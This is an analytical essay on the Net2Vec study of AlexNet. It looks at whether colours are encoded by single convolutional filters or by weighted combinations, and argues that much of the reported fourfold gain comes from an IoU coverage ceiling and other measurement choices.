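Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce a penalty, or loss, on the training images. A concept usually covers a small part of a picture, so a recogniser could get most pixels right by never predicting the concept at all. Fong and Vedaldi prevent this by weighting the two kinds of pixel differently. As they print it, apart from a missing bracket, the loss is

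$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \Big[\alpha\, M(x;w)\, L_c(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(1 - M(x;w)\big)\big(1 - L_c(x)\big)\Big]$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $L_c(x)$ is 1 at labelled pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $1-\alpha$ is the average share of an image that the concept covers. The first term rewards high predictions on the concept, and the second rewards low predictions everywhere else. For a concept that covers a tenth of the average image, $\alpha$ is 0.9, so each labelled pixel counts nine times as much as each unlabelled one. Training goes through the images 30 times, in batches of 64.

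Fong and Vedaldi call this a binary cross-entropy loss, but the printed formula lacks the logarithms of the predictions that such a loss normally contains. They may have left the logarithms out only in the paper. If they also trained without them, this could have affected the results, because the loss can then have several low points and training may settle in a poor one.

### A second test, on whole images

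Outlining a concept is harder than noticing it, so Fong and Vedaldi also train recognisers that only have to say whether an image contains the concept. They average each filter's responses over all positions of the map, multiply the averages by learned weights, and add a constant $b$:

$$f(x; w, b) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k \bar{A}_k(x)\right)$$

where $\bar{A}_k(x)$ is the average response of filter $k$ to the image. Images with and without the concept appear equally often in training and in validation, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

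To see how many filters it takes to recognise a concept, they train weights for the whole layer and rank the filters by the absolute value of their weights. They then keep the top $F$ filters and train new weights for those alone. With $F = 1$, this gives the single-filter result. They repeat this with up to 128 filters in the last three layers, and use the same ranking for the outlining task in conv5, with up to 224 of its 256 filters.

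This test is fairer to the single filter than the outlining test is. It averages the full strength of every response instead of applying a fixed threshold at 0.5%, and the single filter gets a trained weight and constant. For colours, though, it is less useful than the outlining test, because so few Broden images lack a given colour. Those that do may also be unusual in other ways, such as being close-ups of a single texture.

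### The gain for colours

Combinations did better on average on both tasks, from conv1 onwards. The next table shows the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter. It covers 1,189 concepts for whole images but only 682 for outlining, because Broden has no outlines for scenes and textures.

| Layer | Filters | Outlining the concept | Classifying whole images |
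|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 64 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 192 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 384 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 256 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

We can learn very little about colours from these percentages. Only 11 of the 682 concepts (1.6%) are colours, so even if single filters had done better on all of them, the figure for conv1 could still be 91.6%. The claim about colours rests on a separate statement that combinations beat individual filters on colours by up to four times.

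How much "four times" means depends on how well the single filters did. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, give scores on the validation images for six of the eleven colours in conv1. The last column of this table is calculated by multiplication, not measured.

| Colour | Number of the best filter | Its set IoU | Four times that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 21 | 0.0976 | 0.39 |
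| Orange | 52 | 0.0668 | 0.27 |
| Pink | 21 | 0.0384 | 0.15 |
| Green | 37 | 0.0353 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 52 | 0.0253 | 0.10 |
| Grey | 54 | 0.0038 | 0.015 |

The supplement lists scores only for filters that were the best choice for at least 20 concepts. Black, blue, brown, purple and white are missing, evidently because their best filters were the best choice for fewer concepts than that.

Only the single filters for red and orange score above the cut-off of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues use, and pink just misses it. The single filters for the other three colours are very poor detectors. A combination that scored four times as high on green would still agree with the labels on only about one in seven of the pixels that either marks. A fourfold gain on grey would leave the score close to zero.

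Grey scores lowest, as the geometry of the colour cube predicts, because a first-layer filter can't respond to mid-grey without responding at least as strongly to black or white. The rest of the order fits the geometry less well. Orange and pink score higher than green and yellow, even though they lie between other colours while green and yellow sit at corners of the cube, where a single filter can isolate them. One likely reason is that green is far more common in photographs than orange, and a filter that fires at only 0.5% of positions can cover very little of a common colour. This limit lowers the scores of single filters much more than those of combinations, so some of the fourfold gain may come from the scoring method.

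Fong and Vedaldi refer the reader to charts in the supplement for results on individual concepts. Those charts show the twenty object classes of PASCAL VOC, a standard image collection, including aeroplanes, cows and sofas, but no colours. Neither the paper nor the supplement gives a combined score for any single colour, so a reader can't check which colour gained fourfold, in which layer, or how much the other ten gained.

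The largest gains for any concept are up to 0.4 in set IoU and up to 0.5 in accuracy, according to the supplement. These are easier to interpret than a fourfold increase, which can be tiny if the starting score is near zero. A gain of 0.4 on a scale that ends at 1 is substantial whatever the starting point.

Fong and Vedaldi also suggest dividing the best single filter's set IoU by the combination's to measure the filter's contribution to the concept. A fourfold gain means the best filter contributes a quarter. By this measure, the best filter for the most improved colour falls far short of encoding it completely, though a quarter is a large share for one filter out of 64.

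### Colours don't improve with depth

Scores for most kinds of concept rise from layer to layer. Fong and Vedaldi name colours as the notable exception, for both single filters and combinations, but they don't discuss why.

The first layer already receives everything that determines a pixel's colour name, so later layers can't add any information about it, but they can lose some. AlexNet learned to recognise objects, and the colour of a car, for example, doesn't help identify it as a car. The maps also get coarser. Each of the 169 positions in conv5 stands for a whole block of pixels, so a thin red stripe within a block has no position of its own.

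Coarse maps affect results for other concepts. Fong and Vedaldi found that the last convolutional layer of GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1), whose maps have 7 × 7 positions, was worse at outlining concepts than a comparable layer of VGG16, whose maps have 14 × 14 positions. An earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 positions did better than the VGG16 layer. A low score in a late layer may therefore reflect the size of the map as much as what the filters encode.

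### How many filters does a colour take?

In AlexNet's conv5 layer, the average score for outlining materials and parts was highest with 8 filters, for objects with 16, and for colours with 128, half of the layer. At first sight, this suggests that AlexNet uses many more filters to encode a colour such as red than an object such as a dog.

The peak at 128 filters deserves some caution because it applies to conv5, where few filters respond mainly to colour. Fong and Vedaldi ran no such series for outlining in conv1. The peak's position also doesn't show how much the extra filters help, so 32 might do nearly as well as 128. The peaks also partly reflect the training. With perfect training, an extra filter could never lower the score on the training images, because its weight could be zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the decline after 8 filters for materials and parts to unstable training when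 there are more weights to fit. Colours have far more examples than any other category, so their training can probably use many filters that each help a little. A concept with less data might peak early even if the network spread it across just as many filters.

The weights themselves give a hint of what those many filters contribute. Fong and Vedaldi treat each concept's list of weights as a vector, with one dimension for every filter, and sort the 682 vectors from conv5 into 50 groups of similar ones. The colours end up among things that usually have them:

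- green and yellow with trees, hedges and forests
- white and blue with sky and clouds
- brown and orange with wood
- pink, purple and red with meat
- grey with roads, rivers and concrete.

Black shares a group with more than a hundred assorted objects. Arithmetic on the vectors also shows a connection between colours and objects. If we subtract the weights for "green" from those for "grass", the closest remaining concepts are earth, path and brown. The similarities are weak, at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

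This suggests that a recogniser for green in conv5 partly works by recognising plants. That would explain why so many filters help, since there are many kinds of green things and each kind may have its own filters. But such a recogniser would be a poor guide to the colour itself, since it might mark a tree in autumn as green and miss a green car. Fong and Vedaldi didn't test such cases. Repeating the measurement on photographs with altered colours would be useful.

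For whole images, the number of filters needed varied less. Most categories came close to their best accuracy with 50 filters, and scenes needed only about 15. Accuracy averaged over all concepts levelled off at about 40 to 50 filters, with little difference between layers.

The effect of adding filters varied a great deal between objects. In conv5, scores for aeroplanes and sofas kept rising as filters were added, while scores for birds and cows peaked early and then declined slightly. Scores for bottles and chairs were low throughout and fell as soon as a second filter was added. The category averages don't show these differences, and the same may be true of the average for the eleven colours.

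Filters that do well alone also tend to get large weights in the combination. Fong and Vedaldi compared each filter's own score for a concept with its weight, counting negative weights as zero. The two were significantly correlated for 82% of the concepts in conv5, but for only 47% in conv1. Part of the difference is probably statistical, because a correlation over conv1's 64 filters has to be stronger to be significant than one over conv5's 256. The difference may also mean that combinations in conv1 rely more on filters that are poor detectors alone but help to exclude the wrong pixels, like the orange filter in the made-up layer.

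### Where a single filter does better

Fong and Vedaldi write that combinations fail to match the best single filter for around 10% of concepts. That figure fits most of their results, but in conv5 the best single filter outlined 24.3% of the concepts (about 166 of 682) better than a combination did.

They trace the failures in outlining to two causes. Some concepts have very few training images, mostly between 10 and 100, so the weights fit accidental features of those images and do worse on new ones. Others cover less than about 1% of an image on average, which makes training with the weighted loss unstable, especially on the coarse maps of late layers. In the test on whole images, having few training images explains nearly all the failures. Of 133 failures in conv5, 103 were for concepts with at most 20 training images, and all but one were for concepts with fewer than 100.

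In the test on whole images, the combinations' success rate was almost the same in conv5 as in conv1. This fits the explanation that outlining failed more often in deeper layers because small objects are hard to outline on coarse maps. It doesn't support the alternative explanation, that deeper filters match single concepts better and so gain less from being combined.

Neither problem affects colours much. They have by far the most training images in Broden. Every pixel gets exactly one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels, although a rare one such as purple may cover much less. The combined scores for colours are therefore probably among the more reliable ones in the study, but unfortunately they have not been published for individual colours.

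Some combinations may also have scored lower because they were poorly trained. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, used the same loss and found that the weights' starting values mattered. In one layer of YOLOv5, a network that locates objects, training ended with a score of zero for 73.2% of images when all weights started at one, and for 22.2% when they started at zero. In most other layers of that network, the difference was small. They trained on one image at a time, so these rates don't carry over to Net2Vec, but they show that a combination can score badly because of its training rather than its filters.

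Single filters have a different weakness, which doesn't show up in the set IoU. When each image was scored separately, the best conv5 filters for dogs and trains got zero on many pictures that contained a dog or a train, often because the filter didn't fire anywhere in the picture. The best filter for trains also often responded strongly to other things. When images were ranked by the strength of its response, the first one that showed a train came 27th. When they were ranked by the combination's response, most of the top images showed trains or things that look a little like them, including buses and a washing machine.

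### Networks trained without labels

Fong and Vedaldi also examined conv5 in five versions of AlexNet trained by self-supervised learning, which uses a training signal from the data itself instead of class labels. The training tasks included following an object through a video and predicting the sound that goes with a scene. Combinations improved on single filters by a factor of five to six in these networks, compared with two to four in those trained on labels.

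Fong and Vedaldi take this as a sign that self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way. This is plausible, because training a network to name dogs is more likely to produce a filter for dogs than training it to predict sounds. Bau and colleagues had already found relatively few object detectors in self-supervised networks. But a ratio also grows when the single-filter score is very small, so a factor of six doesn't mean that the combinations themselves did especially well. The figures cover all categories together, and Fong and Vedaldi don't report the gain for colours separately.

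### Later comparisons

Mikriukov and colleagues repeated the comparison on six networks published between 2019 and 2021. Three are convolutional, and the other three are or contain vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The concepts were people, vehicles, animals and some household objects. As in AlexNet, single filters did worst and full weighted sums did clearly better. For single filters, they replaced the 0.5% firing threshold with the rule they used for combinations, which counts any response above zero. Single filters therefore do poorly on objects with either a strict or a very loose threshold.

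They also tested combinations of 16 filters, the number at which AlexNet's scores for objects had peaked. These combinations scored lower than the full weighted sums. Mikriukov and colleagues kept the 16 largest weights from the full combination and set the rest to zero, whereas Fong and Vedaldi trained new weights for the filters they kept. Weights trained together with hundreds of others may work badly when most of the others are removed, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that newer networks spread objects over more filters.

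Mikriukov and colleagues' main proposal is to train a separate set of weights for every image and look at how the resulting vectors group together. Weights trained on a single image outlined the object in that image better than weights trained on all images, particularly in the earlier of the layers they compared. This is partly because they had only one image to fit. But the vectors for "car" also formed separate groups for near, mid-distance and distant cars, so no single weighted sum captured everything the network encoded about cars. They tested no colours, but Broden's "red" could well split up in the same way, into highlights, strong reds and deep shadows. If it does, even the 2018 scores for combined filters would understate how much AlexNet's filters encode about red.

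Other recent work on concept vectors has also focused mostly on objects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses Broden with ResNet50, a deeper convolutional network, but keeps only the 148 object concepts that appear in at least 150 images and cover at least 1% of the image area. It looks for them in a late layer, where information about objects tends to be concentrated.

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) does include colours. It compares four methods that divide a network's responses into directions, or fixed weightings of the filters, without specifying the concepts in advance. It then labels the directions by Network Dissection's procedure. In Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1, the methods produced between 291 and 953 directions that matched some Broden concept, but none was labelled with a colour. Combining filters therefore doesn't automatically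 yield colour detectors. This is compatible with a large gain for colours in Net2Vec, because Fong and Vedaldi trained their weights specifically to find each colour, while these methods extract whatever structure is most prominent. Each direction also got only one label, so a direction that responded to green plants would be labelled as a plant detector if that label fitted slightly better.

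## How much of the improvement comes from the way it is measured?

Part of the fourfold gain could appear even if a single filter marked only red pixels. The firing threshold lets each filter mark only 0.5% of all positions, while the average colour covers about 9% of the pixels. A single filter can therefore mark only a small part of a common colour, and adding filters raises the score by marking more of it. The size of this effect can be calculated from the published rules and scores, but it is not itself a published finding.

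### The ceiling on a single filter

Suppose a colour appears in nearly every image and covers a share $p$ of all the pixels. A filter that fires at 0.5% of positions can overlap with it on at most 0.5% of the pixels. The union of the two areas is at least $p$, because it includes the whole colour. For any colour that covers more than 0.5% of the pixels, the score therefore has a ceiling:

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{p}$$

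The limit is approximate, because enlarging a coarse activation map can change the marked area slightly.

If a colour covers 10% of the pixels, a single filter that fires on 0.5% of all pixels can score at most 0.05. Four such filters that fire on different pixels, always correctly, mark 2% of all pixels and score 0.20 together. The combined score is four times as high, even though each filter alone was already correct wherever it fired. The table compares these filters with some whose firing is unrelated to the colour.

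| What marks the pixels | Pixels marked | Marked pixels that have the colour | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flawless filter | 0.5% | 100% | 0.05 |
| Four flawless filters without overlap | 2% | 100% | 0.20 |
| One filter that fires at random | 0.5% | 10% | 0.005 |
| Four random filters without overlap | 2% | 10% | 0.017 |
| A rule that marks every pixel | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |

Four random filters score 3.5 times as high as one. A rule that marks every pixel scores twice as high as a flawless filter, and it would beat any single filter on any colour covering more than about 7% of the pixels.

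A low score is therefore weak evidence that a filter is inaccurate. The best conv1 filter for green, number 37, has a set IoU of only 0.035. To reach that score, about 72% of the pixels it marks must be green if green covers 10% of all pixels, and about 99% if green covers 14%. Fong and Vedaldi don't report how much of the collection each colour covers, so the filter's marks could be moderately accurate or almost all correct.

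The score for grey, 0.0038, really is poor. A filter that fired at random would score about 0.005 on any common colour, so the best of 64 filters apparently does worse than chance. This fits the geometry of the colour cube, where a filter's top 0.5% of responses will tend to miss the greys. A fourfold gain would raise the score for grey to 0.015, which four random filters could also reach.

The ceiling also affects which filters count as detectors. With the cut-off of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues use, no filter can qualify as a detector of a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi count detectors similarly, keeping 0.04 for single filters but requiring 0.20 for combinations. The stricter cut-off accounts for the higher scores of combinations, but one cut-off can't correct for a ceiling that differs between colours.

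### Combinations learn to mark widely

The training loss encourages combinations to mark a lot of pixels, because each labelled pixel has a weight of $1-p$ and each unlabelled one a weight of only $p$. Consider a group of pixels at which the same filters fire, and let $h$ be the share of them that are red. Marking the group reduces the loss if

$$(1-p)\,h > p\,(1-h), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad h > p$$

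The recogniser therefore learns, as far as its weights allow, to mark every group in which red is more common than average. This is true whether or not the loss contains the logarithms missing from the printed formula. If red covers 5% of all pixels, for example, the recogniser learns to mark a group that is 20% red, even though 80% of the group's pixels are not red. Marking that group also raises the IoU if the IoU was below 0.25 beforehand.

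However, marking a wide area can't explain every possible fourfold gain. The best single filter for red scores 0.098, which the ceiling allows only if red covers at most about 5% of the pixels. Marking every pixel would then score no more than 0.05, whereas a fourfold gain would take red to 0.39. A combination could score that high only by separating red from other colours fairly well. The same is true of orange, which covers at most about 7.5% of the pixels and would reach 0.27 with a fourfold gain.

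Green makes up at most 14% of the pixels, and four times its single-filter score is also 0.14, so a rule that marked every pixel as green might score just as well. A fourfold gain might therefore mean very little for green, though it would be impressive for red. Fong and Vedaldi don't say which colour had the fourfold gain.

### Leaves and green

Filter 37 shows how much the ceiling depends on the concept. Its set IoU is 0.191 for "leaves" but 0.035 for "green", although most leaves are green. Fong and Vedaldi score only the images that contain a concept. Nearly every image contains green, so the filter fires on close to 0.5% of the pixels scored for "green". Far fewer images have the label "leaves", and the filter can fire on a much larger share of their pixels. To score 0.191, it must fire on at least 19% of the leaf pixels. If green covered a tenth of the collection, the filter could fire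 on at most 5% of the green pixels.

The comparison suggests a ceiling on the score for green but doesn't prove it, because a first-layer filter also responds to patterns. Filter 37 may prefer the texture of foliage to a smooth green wall. Its scores for other plant concepts, 0.052 for "leaf", 0.033 for "grass" and 0.009 for "foliage", don't show whether it does. "Leaf" and "leaves" are nearly the same concept, so the difference between their scores probably comes more from the images that carry each label than from what the filter detects. Scoring the filter on green within the photographs of leaves would give a fairer comparison.

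### A gain in coverage can still mean a distributed code

If each of four filters responds to a different part of what people call red, the layer needs all four to represent the colour, and each filter is incomplete in the sense that Fong and Vedaldi test for. The four flawless filters in the example could be of this kind, in which case the gain from combining them would be real.

But the same scores could come from a layer in which one filter responds to every shade of red, most strongly to the purest. The threshold would discard most of its correct responses, and other filters would make up for the loss. With a lower threshold, this filter alone would find all the red pixels. Set IoU at a fixed threshold can't distinguish the two layers, although they encode red differently. A simple remedy would be to choose the best threshold for each filter and colour on the training images.

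A better threshold probably wouldn't make single filters do as well as combinations, because a first-layer filter can't isolate brown or grey at any threshold. Single filters also did worse when Mikriukov and colleagues used a threshold of zero, but that comparison covered objects, not colours.

Fong and Vedaldi's test on whole images has no coverage ceiling, because it doesn't threshold the responses. Combinations still did at least as well as single filters for 87.8% of concepts in conv1, which supports the general claim that they carry more information. Guessing is right half the time in this test, so accuracy can at most double from that level. The fourfold gain for colours must therefore come from the outlining task, where the ceiling applies.

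### What lower thresholds reveal

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) studied the responses that the 0.5% threshold discards. They described a filter by a logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and chose the formula with the highest IoU. Their main experiments used the last layer of ResNet18, a deeper convolutional network trained to recognise scenes.

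When the range of responses was widened in steps from the top 0.5% to the top 50%, for 100 randomly chosen filters, colours made up a growing share of the labels and objects a shrinking one. We would expect this if the strict threshold puts colours at a disadvantage.

La Rosa and colleagues argue that the size of the marked area doesn't fully explain the results, because colours and objects have similar average areas in their data yet respond to the change in opposite ways. This argument is weak if the averages cover only the images in which a concept appears. The average colour appears in about 120 times as many Broden images as the average object, so it covers far more of the collection even if the two take up equal areas within an image. Their better argument is that ranges of the same size at the top and bottom of a filter's responses produce different mixes of labels, so the strength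 of the response must matter as well as the number of pixels.

La Rosa and colleagues also divided each filter's non-zero responses into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labelled each range separately. The label for the weakest range was often a union of colours. When they repeated the procedure on untrained networks, all five ranges got labels of this kind. They call these default labels, meaning those the method converges to when responses are random. In the trained ResNet18, the weakest range had a default label for 93% of filters and the next range for 37%, but the upper three almost never had one.

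Default labels arise because large areas overlap by chance. If a union of colours covers half of the pixels and a random mask covers a third, their IoU is 0.25. In ResNet18, the labels for the weakest range averaged 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. A lower threshold would therefore raise the colour scores of single filters partly by removing an unfair limit and partly by adding overlap unrelated to colour.

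However, the weaker responses also affect the network's predictions. Blanking out any one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of ResNet18's predictions, and blanking out only the top 0.5% changed 12.9%. A measurement that keeps only the top 0.5% therefore leaves out much of what a filter passes on to later layers.

### An advantage built into the comparison

Even in a layer where a single filter encoded each concept, a combination could tie with the filter for red by giving that filter all the weight. Fong and Vedaldi count ties in favour of the combination, so their finding that combinations did at least as well as single filters for 91.6% of concepts in conv1 doesn't by itself show that the code is distributed.

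Scoring on images not used for training removes only part of this advantage. It penalises weights that fit chance details of a few training images, but colours have so many examples that almost any pattern that helps in training will also help in validation. If a second filter adds even a little information about red, the combination will score slightly higher on both sets of images. We can therefore learn about the code only from the size of the gain, which the coverage ceiling distorts.

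"Up to four times" is also the largest of several results, and the typical gain could be much smaller. Eleven colours and five layers give 55 comparisons for colours in AlexNet alone.

The two procedures may also differ in an undocumented way. Fong and Vedaldi note that a lone filter with a trained weight can score differently from the best filter without one. They suggest that training sometimes picks a different filter, which is reasonable, and that the trained weight itself changes the result. By the printed formula, a positive weight can't change the result, because it leaves the sum positive at exactly the same positions. A negative weight would leave the mask empty. Perhaps the two procedures treat the blurred edges of enlarged maps differently. If this gives combinations slightly wider masks, it would add to their advantage.

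### The missing constant

The formula puts combinations at a disadvantage because the weighted sum for outlining has no constant term, although the one for classifying whole images does. The combination marks a pixel only if the sum is positive, so without a constant it can mark only positions where at least one filter fires.

In conv1, this limits a combination to 64 × 0.5% = 32% of positions, and to less if the filters fire at the same places. Training can't improve the prediction at the remaining positions, because changing the weights has no effect there. In conv5, the same calculation gives 128%, so it sets no limit.

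The missing constant matters most for colours that a layer represents by the absence of a response. In the toy layer with two filters for red and one for green, no filter responds to blue. A recogniser with a positive constant and negative weights on all three filters would detect blue perfectly, but without the constant it can't mark any blue pixels. In a real first layer, grey and black are likely examples because they barely activate its colour filters. The published method may therefore underestimate how well combinations detect these two colours.

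A fair comparison would also give single filters a constant, which would improve their scores too. A filter with a negative weight and a positive constant marks the 99.5% of positions where it doesn't fire. For a colour that covers 10% of the pixels, this crude mask scores about 0.10, twice what a flawless filter can score by firing. The four flawless filters from the example would then be only twice as good as the best single-filter rule, although the filters themselves hadn't changed.

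### How reliable is IoU as a score?

The problem with coverage is easy to miss because IoU does well in general tests of such scores. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring how well a description fits a unit, such as a filter or a trained weighted sum. For a unit that responds to pets, a good score should favour the label "pet" over "dog", which is too narrow, and "animal", which is too broad.

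Two tests apply this idea. The missing-labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, and the extra-labels test adds random labels until the concept has about twice as many. A reliable score should fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least 90% of the units in each test. IoU fell for 94% of units with missing labels and 99.8% with extra labels, making it one of only five scores to pass.

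Passing these tests offers only limited reassurance for Net2Vec, because they change the labels for a fixed unit, whereas Net2Vec compares two recognisers on the same label, and those recognisers mark very different numbers of pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

The ceiling also makes IoU behave unusually in the tests. The flawless filter that fires on a twentieth of a colour's pixels scores 0.05. Doubling the labels at random halves its score to 0.025, but removing half of them lowers it only to 0.048, because the filter loses half of its correct pixels while the labelled area also halves. For a colour that covers more than about 16% of the pixels, removing half the labels would lower the score by less than 0.001, and the filter would fail the test.

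When the colour covers a much larger area than the filter marks, IoU is nearly the same as the share of the colour that the filter marks. Oikarinen and colleagues tested that share separately as "precision", and the score dropped for only 46% of units in the missing-labels test. They treat the unit's activity as the thing to predict, so their "precision" is what most detection researchers call recall. IoU is a sound score in general, but for common colours at a 0.5% threshold it behaves much like recall, which failed the test.

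In a second comparison, they used units whose meaning they already knew, mostly from the final layers of classifiers, and checked whether each score ranked the correct description above the wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU. They suggest that reducing responses to yes or no discards useful information, and that no single threshold suits every unit.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the score used. In the example with four flawless filters, the correlation between marked pixels and labels rises from 0.21 for one filter to 0.43 for all four, so the same masks that show a fourfold gain in IoU show only a twofold gain in correlation. A filter that fires at random has a correlation of zero. La Rosa and colleagues describe a version of IoU that subtracts the overlap expected by chance. This would also give random masks a score of zero, but the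 flawless filters would still show a fourfold gain, so correcting for chance doesn't remove the coverage ceiling.

### Comparing with pixels and untrained filters

Broden's colour names depend only on a pixel's three values, so a high score for a combination of filters shows only that the information in the pixels is still present in AlexNet and can be extracted with a weighted sum. It doesn't show that AlexNet has learned a concept of red.

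Probes, which are small recognisers trained on a network's responses, are generally hard to interpret because their success depends on the network, the probe's own training and the ease of the task. This is less of a problem for objects, because no weighted sum of three colour values can detect a dog. For colours, we need to know how well the same kind of probe could do without AlexNet's training.

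One baseline would replace the filters with the raw red, green and blue values. Like a first-layer filter, a weighted sum of these values could find much of the red but couldn't isolate grey. If combinations of conv1 filters detected red no better than this baseline, their advantage over single filters would be little evidence of how AlexNet represents the colour. It would mainly show that thresholding each filter at 0.5% discards information present in the raw values.

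The other baseline would be AlexNet with random weights. Untrained filters also tend to prefer some colours to others, so combining 64 of them would probably beat the best single filter by a wide margin. We would compare the trained network's gain with that margin. If combining filters gave a fourfold gain in both networks, we couldn't credit training with the distributed code. If it gave a tenfold gain in the untrained network and only a fourfold gain in the trained one, that would suggest training had concentrated colours in fewer filters.

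Fong and Vedaldi report neither baseline. Bau and colleagues list an untrained AlexNet among the networks they tested, but don't discuss its scores for colours. The closest results to such a baseline are the default labels that La Rosa and colleagues found in untrained networks. These confirm that colour labels can appear without any training, but not how much better combinations of untrained filters would do than single ones.

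Another control would be to replace a label such as "red" with an arbitrary region of the colour cube that covers the same share of the pixels, and again compare the best single filter with a combination. If combining filters helped more for arbitrary regions than for Broden's colour names, that would suggest that individual filters match the names better than they match colours in general. If the gains were about the same, conv1 probably represents the whole range of colours, with no special role for the English names.

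## Are the filters that respond to a colour reserved for it?

Fong and Vedaldi found that about 15% of AlexNet's first-layer filters were each the best single detector for at least 20 concepts. These filters include the best ones for red, orange and green. This overlap may not mean that they respond to anything besides colour, because many of the concepts are objects that usually have the filter's colour. A filter that responds only to red can be the best one for both "red" and "taillight". There is firmer evidence that neighbouring colours share first-layer filters, and that colour-sensitive filters also respond to edges and patterns.

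### Ten filters, 288 concepts

If the 682 outlined concepts were split evenly among conv1's 64 filters, each filter would be the best one for 10.7 concepts. In the supplement, Fong and Vedaldi list ten filters that were each the best for at least 20. Together, these ten were the best for 288 concepts, or 42% of the total. The table covers six of these filters, and its third column gives the number of concepts on which each filter scored above 0.04, the usual cut-off for a detector.

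| Filter | Concepts it was best for | Score above 0.04 | Colour names among them | Other concepts with the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 44 | 6 | red, pink | bird feeder, big top, ring |
| 52 | 26 | 1 | orange, yellow | blanket, food, loudspeaker |
| 37 | 30 | 4 | green | leaves, field, leaf |
| 54 | 21 | 0 | grey | scoreboard, slats, horse-drawn carriage |
| 19 | 25 | 7 | none | aquarium, swimming pool, pool table |
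| 27 | 36 | 3 | none | binder, doors, candelabrum |

Every concept has a best filter, even when all 64 filters are bad at detecting it. Filter 21 was the best for henhouses and forklifts, yet it scored 0.0000 on both on the validation images. Across all ten filters, only 22 of the 288 concepts have a score above 0.04. The number of concepts a filter is best for is therefore a poor measure of how many it encodes.

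The counts from the test on whole images have a similar weakness. In that test, 13 conv1 filters were each the best for at least 30 concepts, but some concepts had so few validation images that a single filter could classify them all correctly by luck. One conv5 filter reached 100% accuracy on golf courses, waterfalls, kiosks and water towers.

### Mixed filters and pure filters

A list like that of filter 21 has two possible explanations. The filter may respond to several unrelated patterns, such as the colour red, the stripes of a circus tent and the outline of a bird feeder. Or it may respond only to reddish colours and therefore score well on any object that tends to be red.

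The list supports the second explanation. Big tops, taillights (0.0529), awnings, telephone booths and meat are often red, and the arms, torsos and people further down have pinkish skin. A patch of 11 × 11 pixels is also too small to show most of these objects. Filter 52 has a similar list, which includes wood, bread, wicker, blankets and food, most of them between yellow and brown. Loudspeakers and microphones fit less well, but their scores are around 0.01, low enough to be due to chance.

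Recolouring the photographs would settle whether a filter is reserved for a colour. A filter reserved for red would stop responding to a bird feeder painted blue and would respond to a red square. Even without new images, one could count how many of the bird-feeder pixels that filter 21 marks are also labelled "red". Fong and Vedaldi do not report either test.

A shared filter is easier to interpret when the concepts exclude each other. The same pixel can be both "red" and "bird feeder", so one filter can detect both concepts in the same pixels. But Broden gives every pixel exactly one colour name, so no pixel is labelled both red and pink. If filter 21 is the best detector for both colours, some of the pixels it marks must be red and others pink.

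The published scores give a rough idea of the proportions. If a colour covers a share $p$ of all pixels and the filter marks 0.5% of them, then the share $h$ of the marked pixels that have the colour is

$$h = \frac{\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}} \cdot \frac{0.005 + p}{0.005}$$

Fong and Vedaldi don't report $p$, but if red and pink each covered 3% of the pixels, about 62% of the pixels that filter 21 marks would be red and 26% pink. If orange and yellow also covered 3% each, about 44% of the pixels that filter 52 marks would be orange and 17% yellow. The rest would have other colour names, probably including brown, given the wood and the bread. So filter 21 appears to respond to red and similar colours, and filter 52 to a range of warm colours.

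Some of this sharing is unavoidable because pink and orange lie between other colours in the colour cube. Filters 21 and 52 each respond to one of them and a neighbouring colour. Training could hardly have produced a first-layer filter that responds only to pink or only to orange, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the network tends to use distributed codes.

Filter 19 shows that colour names can also be too broad. Its listed concepts include aquariums, swimming pools, the sea, lakes and several kinds of screen, which suggests that it responds to a shade of blue or turquoise. But "blue" isn't on the list, so some other filter must be better at detecting what Broden calls blue. If both filters respond only to blues, both are reserved for the colour even though neither covers all its shades.

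In the deeper layer conv5, Fong and Vedaldi found 13 filters that each scored above 0.15 on several concepts. Filter 32 scored 0.31 on swimming pools, 0.26 on aquariums and 0.26 on pool tables, which are also the top three concepts for filter 19 in conv1. Filter 32 may respond to flat blue-green surfaces. Filter 55 responds to washing machines and tunnels, and filter 248 to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley patterns. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that such filters may each respond to one coherent thing that people have no label for.

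### Swapping green for blue

Fong and Vedaldi also looked for sharing in the concepts' weight vectors. They borrowed a technique from research on word meanings that can express analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. In conv5, they took the vector for "grass", added "blue" and subtracted "green". The closest remaining concept was "sky", with a cosine similarity of 0.17, followed by patio and greenhouse at 0.10 and purple and water at 0.09.

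If the analogy holds, the vector for grass contains a part for its colour, which can be swapped for that of another colour. The conv5 filters that help to recognise green would then also help to recognise grass, so they wouldn't be reserved for green.

However, a similarity of 0.17 is very low, corresponding to an angle of about 80°. Two random directions in a space of 256 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.06 in magnitude, and the largest of 682 such values would usually be around 0.2, so 0.17 on its own is no better than chance. The result is interesting because the top concept was such a sensible one, but Fong and Vedaldi show only four calculations and don't say how often others gave sensible answers.

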